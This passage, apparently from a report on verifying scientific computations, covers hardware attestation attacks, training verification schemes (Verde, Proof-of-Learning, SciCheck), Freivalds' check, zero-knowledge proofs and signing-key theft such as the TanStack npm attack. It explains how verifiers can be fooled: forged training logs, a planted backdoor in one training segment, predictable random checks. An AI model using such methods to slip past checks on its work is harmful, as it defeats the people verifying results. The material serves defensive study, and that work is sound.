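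Losing confidentiality would matter to the hospital, but losing attestation is worse for readers of the paper. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines. They also ran work on an unprotected GPU while its attestation still passed. Someone with a stolen attestation key can sign a report containing the approved measurement, the hospital's digest 3be8 and any result, without running trial.py. The report passes every check because the chip maker's certificate for that key is genuine.

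AMD and Intel regard such attacks as outside their products' security guarantees. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the attack also affects 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors but leaves Intel's position unchanged. SecurityWeek described both companies as apparently unconcerned about Battering RAM because it requires physical access. Intel does say that a stricter memory setting on its newer server chips gives additional protection against this type of attack. Updates alone may not be enough. In 2024, the Battering RAM team published an earlier attack, BadRAM, and firmware defenses were added in response. TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), which announces a talk on both attacks, says about $50 of hardware defeated even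 those defenses.

Hugenroth and colleagues suggest that if someone extracts a chip model's key, users could revoke everything built on those machines and rebuild it on newer ones. That works for software, but Ana could repeat her analysis only if the hospital still had the data and permission to use them. If an attack leaves no trace, nobody knows which reports to revoke.

### When the scientist owns the machine

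Cloud customers worry about a provider's administrators, who usually work through software and would have to enter a guarded building to attach an interposer. A journal worries about the author, who can open the case, controls the operating system and has as much time as they like if the laboratory runs trial.py on its own server. AMD and Intel exclude this situation from their threat models. Few biologists could build an interposer, but one person who extracted a key could sign reports for many others.

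A journal should give little weight to a hardware attestation report from a machine in the author's possession. The report rules out casual cheating, such as editing result.json after the run, but not cheating by a determined author with technical help. Birkholz and colleagues note that physical possession allows a number of attacks, and that a verifier may want to trust only particular devices in secure places instead of every device from a given maker.

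For science, this means using machines the author can't get to, such as those in a commercial data center. The attestation report doesn't include the processor's location, so the journal needs a list of machines whose location somebody vouches for. Intel recommends a similar approach, in which server owners can show which platform certificates they hold so that a relying party knows who physically protects each machine. An author would then need an accomplice on the data center's staff to tamper with a machine.

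But if the journal has to trust the data center anyway, an ordinary signature might be enough. For data that anyone may see, a university's computing service could run trial.py on its own server and sign a statement listing the digests of the script, the input and the output. A TEE would add protection against intruders and careless administrators, but it would require more complicated software. A TEE is most useful for private data, because the hospital can send patients.csv to a company whose administrators it doesn't know.

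The hospital could also run the analysis on its own server. It already holds the data, so it would learn nothing new from an attack that read the memory. Readers would have to trust the hospital not to forge the report, which is reasonable unless its doctors are also authors of the paper.

Hugenroth and colleagues propose running the same reproducible build on hardware from different makers and accepting the program only if all the digests agree. One uncompromised TEE is then enough to expose a false result. The laboratory could run trial.py this way in two data centers, provided the script gives identical output on both processors. This would be much weaker in the author's own server room, since the TEE.fail attack worked on both Intel and AMD machines.

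Laboratory instruments are harder to move out of reach. Even if a TEE protects the program that signs the readings, as Microsoft's researchers recommended, the plate reader has to stay in the laboratory, where the people whose results it is meant to authenticate have access to it.

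## Checking a computation by re-running it or proving it

A reader of an attested result must trust the chip maker and whoever guards the machine. Someone who has the data and the program can avoid this by re-running the analysis. The binding laboratory's curve fit takes seconds to re-run, and getting K = 42.0000001 instead of 42 is no reason to worry.

Large computations are harder to repeat. Suppose the laboratory has since measured thousands of drugs and trains a neural network to predict K for drugs it has not tested. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights in many small steps. Each step takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient (how the error would change if each weight moved slightly) and shifts the weights to reduce the error. One pass through all the examples is an epoch. A reviewer who repeats the training with the same data and code will almost certainly get different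 final weights from the laboratory's, even if everyone was honest.

### Why honest runs differ

One cause is rounding, which can give two servers different totals for the same wells if they add them in different orders. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that adding the same eight numbers, whose true sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

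GPUs split a sum across many cores, and different GPU models split and round it differently. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) multiplied two lists of four numbers whose exact product is 0.002. NVIDIA's A100 returned 0.0020 and its L40S returned 0.

The order of additions can also change between runs on one machine, because some GPU programs, called kernels, add each core's contribution whenever that core finishes. In *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, Alpay and Başaran (2026) got identical matrix products every time on one NVIDIA card, but the results of kernels that add values into scattered positions varied by up to 8 parts in 100,000.

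Language model servers add another problem because they process many users' requests together, and the size of the group affects how the kernels split their sums. Thinking Machines sent one request to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times, with random word choice switched off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words), after which 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Kernels that always split sums the same way made all 1,000 answers identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, work that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with these kernels.

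Training a model usually begins from random weights, and two runs with different starts end at different weights that may predict equally well. A reviewer can begin from the laboratory's own initial weights and use the same batches, but rounding differences still build up over thousands of steps.

### Forcing identical results

RepOps (Reproducible Operators) is a software library that makes different GPUs produce the same bits. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes how it multiplies matrices. Each entry of the result is a sum of many products. The GPU may compute different entries at the same time and in any order, but RepOps always adds the products within an entry in the same order.

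Large matrix products took about 35% longer with RepOps on one GPU and 60% to 70% longer on another. Training a language model with a billion parameters took 67% longer on a data-center GPU and 374% longer on a cheaper one with less memory. RepOps also works only with 32-bit numbers and one GPU per participant. Developers usually train large models on many GPUs, often with 16-bit numbers.

With Hawkeye, the checker does the extra computation instead. Badash and colleagues fed chosen numbers to NVIDIA's matrix units to discover the order in which they add and round, then wrote a program that imitates them on a CPU. Its results matched the GPU's bit for bit in 100,000 random products of 16 × 16 matrices. The checker only needs to know which GPU the original run used. But a 4,096 × 4,096 product takes 41 to 53 seconds, versus roughly a millisecond on a GPU, so the method suits a few disputed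 products better than a whole training run. Badash and colleagues have not yet connected it to a complete model.

### Verde

When a computation gives identical results each time it is run, a method called refereed delegation can settle disagreements about its output. A client gives the same job to two or more providers, and if their answers differ, a referee with little computing power works out which one is wrong. Arun and colleagues at Gensyn adapted this method to neural networks in *Verde*. According to the paper, the company wants anyone, from data centers to MacBook owners, to be able to sell computing power.

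Suppose two providers train the laboratory's network for 8,000 steps from the same weights and data and report different final digests. Each saved a checkpoint, a copy of the full training state, every 400 steps.

1. Both send the referee the digests of their 20 checkpoints. The digests match up to step 3,200 and differ at 3,600.
2. Both repeat those 400 steps and save a checkpoint every 20. The digests match up to step 3,460 and differ at 3,480.
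3. Both repeat those 20 steps and save every one. The digests match at step 3,471 and differ at 3,472.
4. For that single step, both list every operation in order, with digests of its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation where the lists differ.
5. If the lists differ only in that operation's output, the referee redoes the operation and rejects the provider who got it wrong. If they differ in the type of operation or its inputs, the referee can settle the matter from the client's description of the model and the earlier digests.

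The providers repeat only 420 of the 8,000 steps, about 5%. The referee's work takes roughly a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

The method identifies the correct result if at least one provider is honest. But if the providers collude, they can report the same wrong digest, and no dispute arises. The method also requires at least two full training runs, each slowed by RepOps. For a published paper, the laboratory could act as one provider, but somebody else would have to pay for the other.

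### Proof-of-Learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) describes an earlier method, in which the trainer saves the weights every k steps and records which data each step used. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the next k steps and accepts the result if it falls within a set distance of the next checkpoint. To avoid repeating the full run, the verifier checks only the largest weight changes in each epoch, on the assumption that a forged log would contain large jumps. One aim was to let a model's owner prove that they had trained it, which a thief with a copy of the weights could not do.

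*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) soon described a way to forge such a log. The thief invents starting weights, saves closely spaced points on the straight line from there to the stolen weights, and then constructs training data that barely move the weights. When the verifier repeats any interval, the result stays near its starting point, which is also near the next saved point, so the check passes.

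Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that this forgery needs a generous tolerance, and that a verifier can defeat it by checking shorter intervals. They also built forgeries that took a fraction of the computation and worked across different settings. A forger who knows that the verifier picks the largest changes can control which ones it checks. The tolerance is also hard to set, because nobody has a precise model of how much honest runs vary. Fang and colleagues concluded that making proof-of-learning provably robust would require a better understanding of how training works.

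### SciCheck

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, apply the same idea to scientific work but choose the intervals at random. The scientist experiments freely, then posts a blueprint for each training run that they want someone to verify. The blueprint specifies the data, the network's design and the training procedure. The check then works like this:

1. The scientist trains the network in segments of 50 steps. For each segment they save a checkpoint at the start, the list of batches and the weights at the end.
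2. After each epoch, they combine the digests of that epoch's segments into a Merkle tree, the pairwise hashing that transparency logs use, and publish the final digest on a shared ledger.
3. The verifier draws segments at random, using a value that did not exist when the scientist published the digest, such as the digest of the ledger's next block.
4. The scientist hands over the drawn segments and may delete the others. This needs 5 to 17 times less storage than keeping every checkpoint.
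5. The verifier confirms that the segments match the published digest, repeats the 50 steps and compares the weights at the end.

The verifier divides the distance between the two sets of final weights by the distance the weights moved during the segment. An honestly computed segment gives a number near 0, and a segment that nobody computed gives 1. To set the tolerance, the verifier trains a network under the same blueprint, repeats some of its segments and multiplies the largest error by ten.

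#### The chance of detection

Suppose the scientist fabricated a share s of the segments. A random draw lands on an honest segment with probability 1 − s. The fabrication goes unnoticed only if all k draws land on honest segments, which has probability (1 − s)^k. The chance of catching it is therefore:

detection = 1 − (1 − s)^k

If a tenth of the run is fabricated, s is 0.1. Checking 22 segments then has about a 90% chance of detecting the fabrication, because 0.9 to the 22nd power is about 0.10.

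| Segments checked | 1% fabricated | 10% fabricated | 30% fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 97% |
| 22 | 20% | 90% | more than 99.9% |
| 44 | 36% | 99% | more than 99.9% |

The number of segments needed does not depend on the length of the run, so checking 22 gives a 90% chance of detection whether the run has ten thousand steps or ten million. Drawing segments without repeats makes detection slightly more likely. But the method is poor at finding small changes. In the runs that Nguyen and colleagues tested, a scientist who altered one segment, for example to plant a backdoor, would have had a 1.5% to 12% chance of being caught.

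#### Results

The experiments used three kinds of network with 100,000 to 500,000 weights, which is tiny by current standards. In a quarter of the 1,620 runs, the scientist trained honestly. In the others, the scientist reversed the sign of some gradients, corrupted some training examples, or stopped early and fabricated the rest. The verifier checked ten segments of each run.

| | Particle-physics classifier | Cat-or-dog image classifier | Handwritten-digit encoder |
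|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.966 | 0.906 | 0.976 |
| Honest runs rejected | 0% | 4.4% | 0% |
| Dishonest runs accepted | 4.4% | 5.7% | 3.7% |

F1 combines the share of dishonest runs that the check caught with the share of rejections that were justified. A perfect check scores 1, and rejecting every run would score 0.40.

SciCheck rejected every run with reversed gradients or corrupted examples, because these changes affect every segment. The only dishonest runs it accepted were partly fabricated. When 10% of the run was fabricated, 31% to 47% of runs passed, close to the 35% that the formula predicts for ten segments. No runs passed when half the run was fabricated.

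#### Why statistics missed fabricated runs

SciCheck also has a statistical test that needs no checkpoints. The scientist reports measurements such as the size of the gradient at every step, and the verifier compares them with the same measurements from their own run. The test is good at detecting reversed gradients. If someone reverses a share s of the gradient's entries, a measure of how consistently the entries point one way falls to about (1 − 2s)² of its value in an honest run, so reversing 30% leaves about 16%.

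The forger in these experiments trained honestly at first, then copied the measurements from the last real epoch and added a little random noise. The copies looked real because they came from real training. When Nguyen and colleagues paired a random fabricated run with a random honest one, no detector rated the fabricated run as more suspicious in over 56% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

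#### Cost and limits

Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as training the network again, mostly because the verifier trains a network for comparison. Retraining alone would not verify the result, since the new weights would differ from the scientist's even if the scientist was honest. Repeating the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds. On two of the networks, repeating the segments did as well as the full procedure, and on the image classifier it did slightly better. The statistics therefore seem to add little when checkpoints are available, though the verifier would still need some honest segments to set the tolerance.

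The tolerance was a problem for the image classifier, whose GPU kernels do not give the same result every time. The tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, and at 0.84 a segment's reported weights could be off by most of the distance they had moved and still pass.

Nguyen and colleagues have not yet built the ledger part, and they did not test the system against a forger who tries to get past the re-execution. Two gaps in the protocol also need fixing. If the verifier reveals the draws one epoch at a time, a scientist who has seen all ten draws knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. The protocol also doesn't require each segment to start where the previous one ended, so a scientist could commit segments from one run and submit the network from another. SciCheck checks only the runs that someone posts, so it does not prevent selective reporting.

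### Methods for larger models

*OVIG* (Su, Yao et al., 2026) addresses the tolerance problem by comparing gradients instead of weights. It sets the limit by repeating honest training on different GPUs and measuring how far the gradients differ. None of the attacks tested evaded detection, even with checkpoints 2,000 steps apart. These included one designed to stay just inside the limit while changing selected predictions, a kind of attack that succeeded against Proof-of-Learning even with a checkpoint at every step. OVIG added 14.3% to the computation, and at most 1.1% of its checks rejected honest work. It does not aim to detect changes that leave no visible trace in the gradients, and it relies on a committee with an honest majority.

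*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a way to check the training reported in machine-learning papers. A program that runs alongside the training adds each step to a signed hash chain, with a digest of the data and a short fingerprint of the weights, and occasionally replays a step. The fingerprint comes from multiplying the weights by a fixed matrix. Anyone who tampers with the weights must either alter so many that a replay is likely to detect it, or change the fingerprint. The method added at most 19% to the training time of a language model with 2 billion parameters. A reader can then ask whether a particular text, such as a benchmark's test questions, was in the training data.

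However, the program runs on the trainer's own computer and protects its keys only with deliberately scrambled code. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge its behavior or extract the code. This assumption seems optimistic when the trainer controls the machine and has plenty of time.

### Freivalds' check

Some calculations are much easier to check than to repeat. One is matrix multiplication, which takes up most of a neural network's computing time. In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quick way to check the product. To test a claim that A × B = C, the verifier picks a random list of numbers x and compares A(Bx) with Cx.

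Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Someone reports that their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last number should be 50. If each entry of x is 0 or 1, there are four possible tests:

| x | Bx | A(Bx) | Cx | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Passes |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, **51**) | Fails |
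| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, **94**) | Fails |

Half of the choices expose the error in this case, and at least half do for any wrong matrix of any size, so the chance of missing the error in k independent tests is at most 1 in 2^k. Twenty tests bring this below one in a million. Testing saves a lot of computation when the matrices are big. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices by the standard method takes about 69 billion multiplications, while one test takes about 50 million.

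#### A measurement log with built-in checks

Alpay and Başaran used this test in a log of GPU speed measurements. Digests link every number in their paper to the raw measurement it came from and to the result of a check, and a reader can verify the archive offline. The check matters because processors sometimes make mistakes without reporting an error. They cite studies of large data centers that found roughly one faulty processor core in a thousand.

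Because of rounding, even a correct product doesn't pass exactly, so they measured the mismatch for correct products on each device and set the tolerance at three times the largest. In one test with 16-bit numbers, the tolerance was 0.0006 and a correct product had a mismatch of 0.0003. After they flipped a single bit in the product, the mismatch rose to 0.002 and the check rejected it. The log stores the random seeds that generated the input matrices, so a reader can recreate the inputs and check a GPU's result on an ordinary computer.

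A cheat must not be able to predict x. In the example above, someone who knew that the checker would use (1, 0) could put anything in the second column of C. Alpay and Başaran at first published the seed for x so that others could repeat the check, then showed that a cheat who knew it could pass off a product that was wrong by half its total size. Getting the same answer from four GPUs didn't help, because the cheat could corrupt all four in the same way. They solved this by computing x from a hash of the claimed product, so that any change to the product also changes the test. If x contains only 0s and 1s and the checker runs only eight tests, a cheat could still try a few hundred false products until one passed, so this simple version needs many more tests.

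*Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) applies the same principle differently, by fixing the claimed product before drawing a secret random x.

The test covers only matrix products. Other operations in neural networks, such as the one that turns scores into probabilities, must be checked separately or re-run in full.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

To use any of these methods, the checker needs at least some of the data. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that someone ran a computation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. In the clinical trial example, the hospital could prove this statement:

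"There is a file with digest 3be8, and running trial.py on it gives result.json."

Readers would learn that the statement is true and nothing more about the patients than result.json already reveals. They would not have to trust a chip maker, because the guarantee is mathematical. Whoever makes the proof needs the data, so the hospital would have to make the proof itself or trust someone else with patients.csv.

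In outline, the software rewrites the program as a long list of equations between its intermediate values, such as "value 7 = value 3 × value 5". The prover commits to all the values with something similar to a digest. Random numbers then combine the equations into a few, much as x combines the columns of a matrix in Freivalds' check, so a single false equation almost certainly makes at least one of the combined equations false. The prover also adds random masks, so the values the checker sees reveal nothing about the data.

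The difficulty is cost. Arun and colleagues estimated in 2025 that making a proof costs at least 10,000 times as much as running the program. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, compare the leading systems:

| System | What it proves | Largest model | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | One use of a model | 81 million parameters | About an hour |
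| zkLLM | One use of a language model | 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One step of fine-tuning | 13 billion parameters | About 250 seconds |

VeriLoRA covers a form of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) that needs less computation because it adjusts only a small set of added weights. At 250 seconds a step, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take 29 days. Training steps are easier to prove for small models. Liu and Sharma cite a 2025 system that proves a step for a model with 10 million parameters in under a second.

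Checking a proof is quick. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), zkLLM took 388 seconds to make a 183 kB proof for a model with 7 billion parameters, and the proof took 2.4 seconds to check. The paper's own method makes proofs in milliseconds by opening a random sample of the computation, but the guarantee is weaker and the proof includes some of the model's weights.

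These systems also prove a slightly different calculation from the one a GPU performs. They need exact arithmetic, so they convert the model's numbers to a fixed number of digits. If the laboratory published a prediction computed in the usual way, the proof would cover a converted copy of its network, which might give a slightly different K.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose proving the GPU's actual arithmetic for randomly chosen parts of a training run, while independent devices record the traffic between computers. They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a very large model and that a working version would take about three years to build. They have not built it yet, and they list 13 unsolved problems.

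### The data are given

Every method in this section takes its input data as given. In Verde the client provides the training data, and in SciCheck the blueprint specifies it. SciCheck caught the corrupted examples because the verifier repeated the steps with an uncorrupted copy. If someone had altered the readings before the laboratory posted its blueprint, both sides would have trained on them and every segment would have matched. Freivalds' check likewise doesn't test whether the entries of A and B are correct.

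A zero-knowledge proof has the same limit and also hides the data, so it would be no better than a hardware attestation report at exposing invented patients. For the binding laboratory, only the plate reader's signature on plate.csv connects the computation to a measurement, and whether that signature can be trusted depends on who holds the plate reader's key.

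## Stolen, misused and expired signing keys

The plate reader, the cleaning server and the fitting server each have a private key, and the head of the laboratory has one for signing the layout. Anyone who copies one of these keys can make signatures that pass every check. The laboratory has to protect its keys while students come and go, and readers may want to check its signatures long after everyone who made them has left.

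### The life of a key

Someone creates a key, stores it, uses it, and eventually replaces it with a new one, which is called rotation. Its certificate may expire on schedule or be revoked early. Each stage involves a choice that costs a laboratory something:

| Stage | Choice | Cost to the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | One shared key, or one for each person | A shared key can't show who signed, and needs replacing whenever a student who had a copy leaves. Personal keys mean a new certificate for every newcomer |
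| Storage | A file on a computer, or a hardware device | Anyone can copy a file without leaving a trace. A device can break or go missing, and the key goes with it |
| Use | A person approves each signature, or a server signs automatically | Approval takes time. An automatic signer also signs whatever an intruder on the server gives it |
| Rotation | Every year, or rarely | Yearly rotation over 30 years leaves 30 public keys for readers to find. A single key for 30 years puts all the data at risk from one theft |
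| Revocation | At the first suspicion, or after an investigation | Quick revocation can make honest files fail their checks. Delay gives a thief more time |
| Expiry | After minutes, or after years | Short-lived certificates need proof of when each signature was made. With long-lived ones, a former student's copy keeps working |

Once a laboratory stops using a signing key, it can delete the private half so that no one can steal it later. It must keep the public half, the certificate and the proof of signing dates for as long as anyone may want to check the data.

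Volunteers often managed their own signing keys badly, as PyPI found in 2023. The registry had long let developers upload signatures made with PGP, an older system based on long-lived personal keys. Stufft (2023), in *Removing PGP from PyPI*, reported that 1,069 keys had made about 50,000 signatures in three years. About 30% of the keys were missing from the main public servers where users would look for them, and nearly half of the others had expired or had no valid link to an identity. Users could meaningfully verify only 36% of the keys. PyPI stopped accepting PGP signatures and later introduced its present attestations.

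In the forum thread *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI*, one participant objected that some projects had avoided the feature because PyPI's administrators kept signalling that they might drop it. That may explain why few people signed, but not why so many of the keys were unusable. *Ergonomic codesigning for the Python ecosystem* (2023), a conference talk, points to the work PGP requires of signers, who have to store keys safely and plan for expiry and revocation, and of users, who have to maintain their own lists of trusted keys.

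### Microsoft's 2016 key

Professional teams can also lose control of a key. In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login tokens and read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone.

Microsoft created the key in 2016 to sign logins to consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021, but it still worked two years later. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, explains that Microsoft rotated these keys by hand and stopped after a major outage linked to that process in 2021. The company also had no automatic alert for keys that were too old. According to Wiz's *Storm-0558 Update*, the key had an expiry date in April 2021, but Microsoft's systems did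 not enforce it and went on accepting the key.

The key should also not have worked for business email. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains that the mail system's developers wrongly assumed a shared library checked which key could sign for which accounts. The binding laboratory would make the same mistake if its software accepted the fitting server's signature on a plate reading. The list of authorised keys in an in-toto layout prevents this.

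State Department staff noticed the intrusion on 15 June, and Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June. It is still unclear how the thieves got the key. In September 2023 Microsoft said the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. In March 2024 it corrected this, because it had not found any crash dump that contained the key. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when the thieves stole the key.

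### The TanStack attack

Build services such as GitHub avoid this danger by using logins that last only minutes, but an attack in May 2026 succeeded without stealing a long-lived key. TanStack is an open-source project that makes JavaScript packages for websites, one of which is downloaded more than 12 million times a week. According to Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), an attacker published two malicious versions of each of 42 TanStack packages on npm between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC on 11 May.

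The attacker combined three weaknesses:

1. One of the project's automated workflows ran code that an outsider had proposed, and gave it the project's own permissions.
2. That code altered a cache, a store of downloaded components that the project's release workflow later reused.
3. When the release workflow ran, the altered components took its temporary login token from the computer's memory and used it to publish the packages.

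InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) relays TanStack's account that an outsider submitted the code used in the attack on 10 May. The damage came a day later, when the maintainers accepted unrelated changes, which started the release workflow.

The packages carried valid build provenance that named the correct repository, workflow and build service. A user who compared these names with the expected ones would still have accepted the packages.

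The malware ran as soon as someone installed a package. It collected passwords, cloud credentials and access keys from the machine, and if the victim maintained other packages, it tried to publish infected versions of those too. Outside researchers noticed within about 20 minutes. TanStack admitted that detection could have taken far longer if the malware had not broken the project's tests. Both release runs failed, but by then the packages were already on npm.

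The infection spread to more than 170 packages, some of which research code may use. Mistral (2026), a French AI company, traced infected versions of its software to a developer's device. The npm versions did not work, but importing version 2.4.6 of its Python package, *mistralai*, on a Linux computer started a program that collected credentials. That version stayed on PyPI for about three hours. The attacker also published a malicious version of *guardrails-ai*, a Python package for building AI applications. Gurucul, a security company, reports that this attack began with an employee's stolen GitHub access token.

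If the AI agent in the binding laboratory had installed *mistralai* 2.4.6 on the cleaning server that evening, and the server kept its signing key in an ordinary file, the malware in that release might have copied the key. The thief could then have signed false versions of clean.csv for years.

According to GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026), version 2.4.6 of this package had no matching source revision or release run because the attacker had bypassed Mistral's usual publishing process. A user who accepted only packages with provenance from that process would have rejected this version.

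### What SLSA's levels would have stopped

Several reports said the TanStack packages had valid SLSA Level 3 attestations. The SLSA project replied that the attestations were genuine but the build service met only Level 2. npm's built-in provenance carries the signed record that Level 2 requires, but doesn't guarantee the isolation that Level 3 requires. The attack broke isolation twice: one run altered a cache that a later build used, and code inside that build reached the login that authorised the signing. A Level 3 service would have blocked the attacker's route through the cache. Moving from Level 2 to Level 3 means users trust the build service instead of every developer who can influence the build. On GitHub, developers reach Level 3 by using a shared workflow instead of writing their own, so users also have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

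No build level would have stopped TanStack's workflow from running an outsider's code with the project's permissions. The same mistake could expose other credentials even when no build is involved. Neither the build levels nor a reproducible build shows whether the source code is safe.

SLSA suggests further checks. Its newer Source Track records how each change to the source code was approved, so users can require evidence of review. An alert for packages published by failed runs would have caught both TanStack releases. An independent rebuilder would not have used the poisoned cache, so its packages would have been clean. If the builds were reproducible, comparing those packages with the published ones would have exposed the attack.

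The same kind of attack on a GitHub workflow that runs clean.py could produce a valid attestation for a false clean.csv, but re-running clean.py on the signed plate.csv would expose the false file.

GitHub closed some of the gaps in June 2026. It stopped less trusted workflows from changing caches that others use, and changed a widely used component so that it no longer fetches outsiders' code by default in the risky situations. npm now offers staged publishing, which holds a new version until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor, but projects have to turn this on.

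### Replacing exposed keys

The attack also exposed long-lived signing keys at OpenAI. The malware infected two employees' devices, which had access to source code repositories containing the signing certificates for the company's Windows, macOS and iOS apps. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports no evidence that anyone misused the certificates. The company had replaced its macOS certificates the month before, after an attack on Axios, another widely used JavaScript package.

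OpenAI announced the exposure on 13 May but scheduled the revocation of its macOS certificate for 12 June. Immediate revocation could have made Macs block genuine copies of its apps that people were downloading or opening for the first time. In the meantime, OpenAI arranged to stop new notarizations, the Apple approvals that macOS checks for before opening a downloaded app. It also looked through past notarizations for software it had not signed.

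Replacing stolen credentials can fail if even one is missed. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) says the software company replaced the credentials it believed the malware had taken on 11 May, but overlooked one. An attacker used it to copy all the company's code repositories and demanded a ransom, which Grafana Labs refused to pay. The company then had to examine 1,200 repositories for tampering. A laboratory would have similar trouble if it did not know which former students, old instruments and servers still held keys.

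Revoking credentials too quickly can also do harm. On some infected machines, the malware checked every minute whether a stolen GitHub token still worked and could try to erase the user's files if it did not, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. It seems safer to disconnect an infected computer and copy its data before revoking anything.

### A thousand datasets signed with a stolen key

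OpenAI could ask its users to install newly signed apps, but an archive can't replace datasets that people have already cited and copied. Suppose a laboratory signs 1,000 genuine datasets with one key between 2026 and 2031. On 14 January 2031 someone steals a laptop that holds the key, and the laboratory discovers the theft and revokes the key's certificate on 2 March.

If the checking software rejects every signature from a revoked certificate, all 1,000 datasets fail, as honest photographers' pictures did when Nikon withdrew its certificates. If the software accepts signatures dated before the theft, the thief can set a computer's clock back to 2028 and sign a fake. Trusted timestamps, which follow the IETF's RFC 3161, solve this problem.

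The laboratory could sort its datasets like this:

| Datasets | Evidence of date | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 940 | Timestamp before 14 January 2031 | The signature predates the theft, so the reader can still rely on it |
| 15 | Timestamp between 14 January and 2 March | The laboratory or the thief could have signed it |
| 45 | No timestamp | The reader can't tell it from a backdated fake |

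The comparison has to use the date of the theft, 14 January, instead of the date of the revocation. A certificate authority can record both dates when it revokes a certificate. If the date of the theft is unknown, as with Microsoft's key, the laboratory has to use the last date on which it is sure that nobody else had the key. Anything it signed after that date needs other evidence. Microsoft learned of the misuse in June 2023 but could not rule out a theft in 2021, so in a comparable case the laboratory might be unable to rely on two years of signatures.

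A transparency log can reveal what else a thief signed with a stolen key, whereas a timestamp only proves the age of a file that the reader already has. If the laboratory's signatures count only when they appear in a public log, any fake signed with the stolen key would have to appear there, after the theft. Staff can look through the log for entries they don't recognise, much as OpenAI did with its notarization records.

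For the 60 doubtful datasets, the laboratory could compare its files with independent copies, such as those Zenodo received before the theft, or with the plate reader's signed files. It could then publish one list of all the confirmed digests, signed with a new key. Readers would have to trust the laboratory's word for any dataset without independent evidence.

Thieves can steal a time-stamping authority's key too, and could then backdate timestamps. RFC 3161 suggests getting timestamps from two different authorities, so that a thief would need both keys. Entries in a log that independent monitors watch are harder to backdate.

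### Ageing algorithms

Someone who could compute private keys from public ones could forge signatures without stealing a key. For an archive, this would be like the theft of every key of that type at once, on an unknown date if whoever found the method kept it secret. The weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography reported in December 2026 makes this a practical concern. Sigstore, for example, uses elliptic-curve signatures by default.

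An old signature can survive the failure of its algorithm if someone protects it in time. For plate.csv, the procedure might be:

1. In 2026, the plate reader signs the file with an elliptic-curve key, and the laboratory gets a timestamp.
2. In 2027, while forging these is still impractical, the archive gets a new timestamp from an authority that uses a post-quantum algorithm. It covers the file, the signature and the first timestamp.
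3. The archive repeats this whenever the newest algorithm starts to look weak.

A reader in 2056 starts with the newest timestamp and works backwards. The 2027 timestamp shows that the signature and the first timestamp existed before anyone could forge them. If the archive doesn't add a new timestamp until after the algorithm fails, that timestamp proves only that the file existed on the later date, and the archive can't recreate the missing evidence.

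The archive also has to plan for the hash function to weaken. If researchers learn to make two files with the same SHA-256 digest, a new timestamp on the old digest would cover both files, so the archive would have to compute a new digest from plate.csv itself with a stronger function. The IETF's Evidence Record Syntax, a 2007 standard, sets out procedures for renewing both timestamps and digests. It also lets one timestamp cover many files by combining their digests in a hash tree, so the archive could renew all 1,000 datasets at once.

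Post-quantum signatures are larger than a common elliptic-curve signature, which takes 64 bytes. Among NIST's post-quantum standards, the smallest ML-DSA signature takes 2,420 bytes and the smallest SLH-DSA signature 7,856 bytes. Even with SLH-DSA, signatures for 1,000 datasets would take less than 8 MB. SLH-DSA depends only on the security of hash functions, which the archive has to trust anyway, so it seems a good choice for long-term storage. A laboratory could also sign with two unrelated algorithms, so that a forger would have to break both.

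Signing algorithms and keys are harder to replace in laboratory instruments than in archives. In a 2024 draft, NIST proposed ending federal use of RSA and elliptic-curve signatures after 2035. A plate reader bought now may still be running then, so buyers have reason to ask whether its maker can update both the algorithm and the key.

### Comparing the remedies

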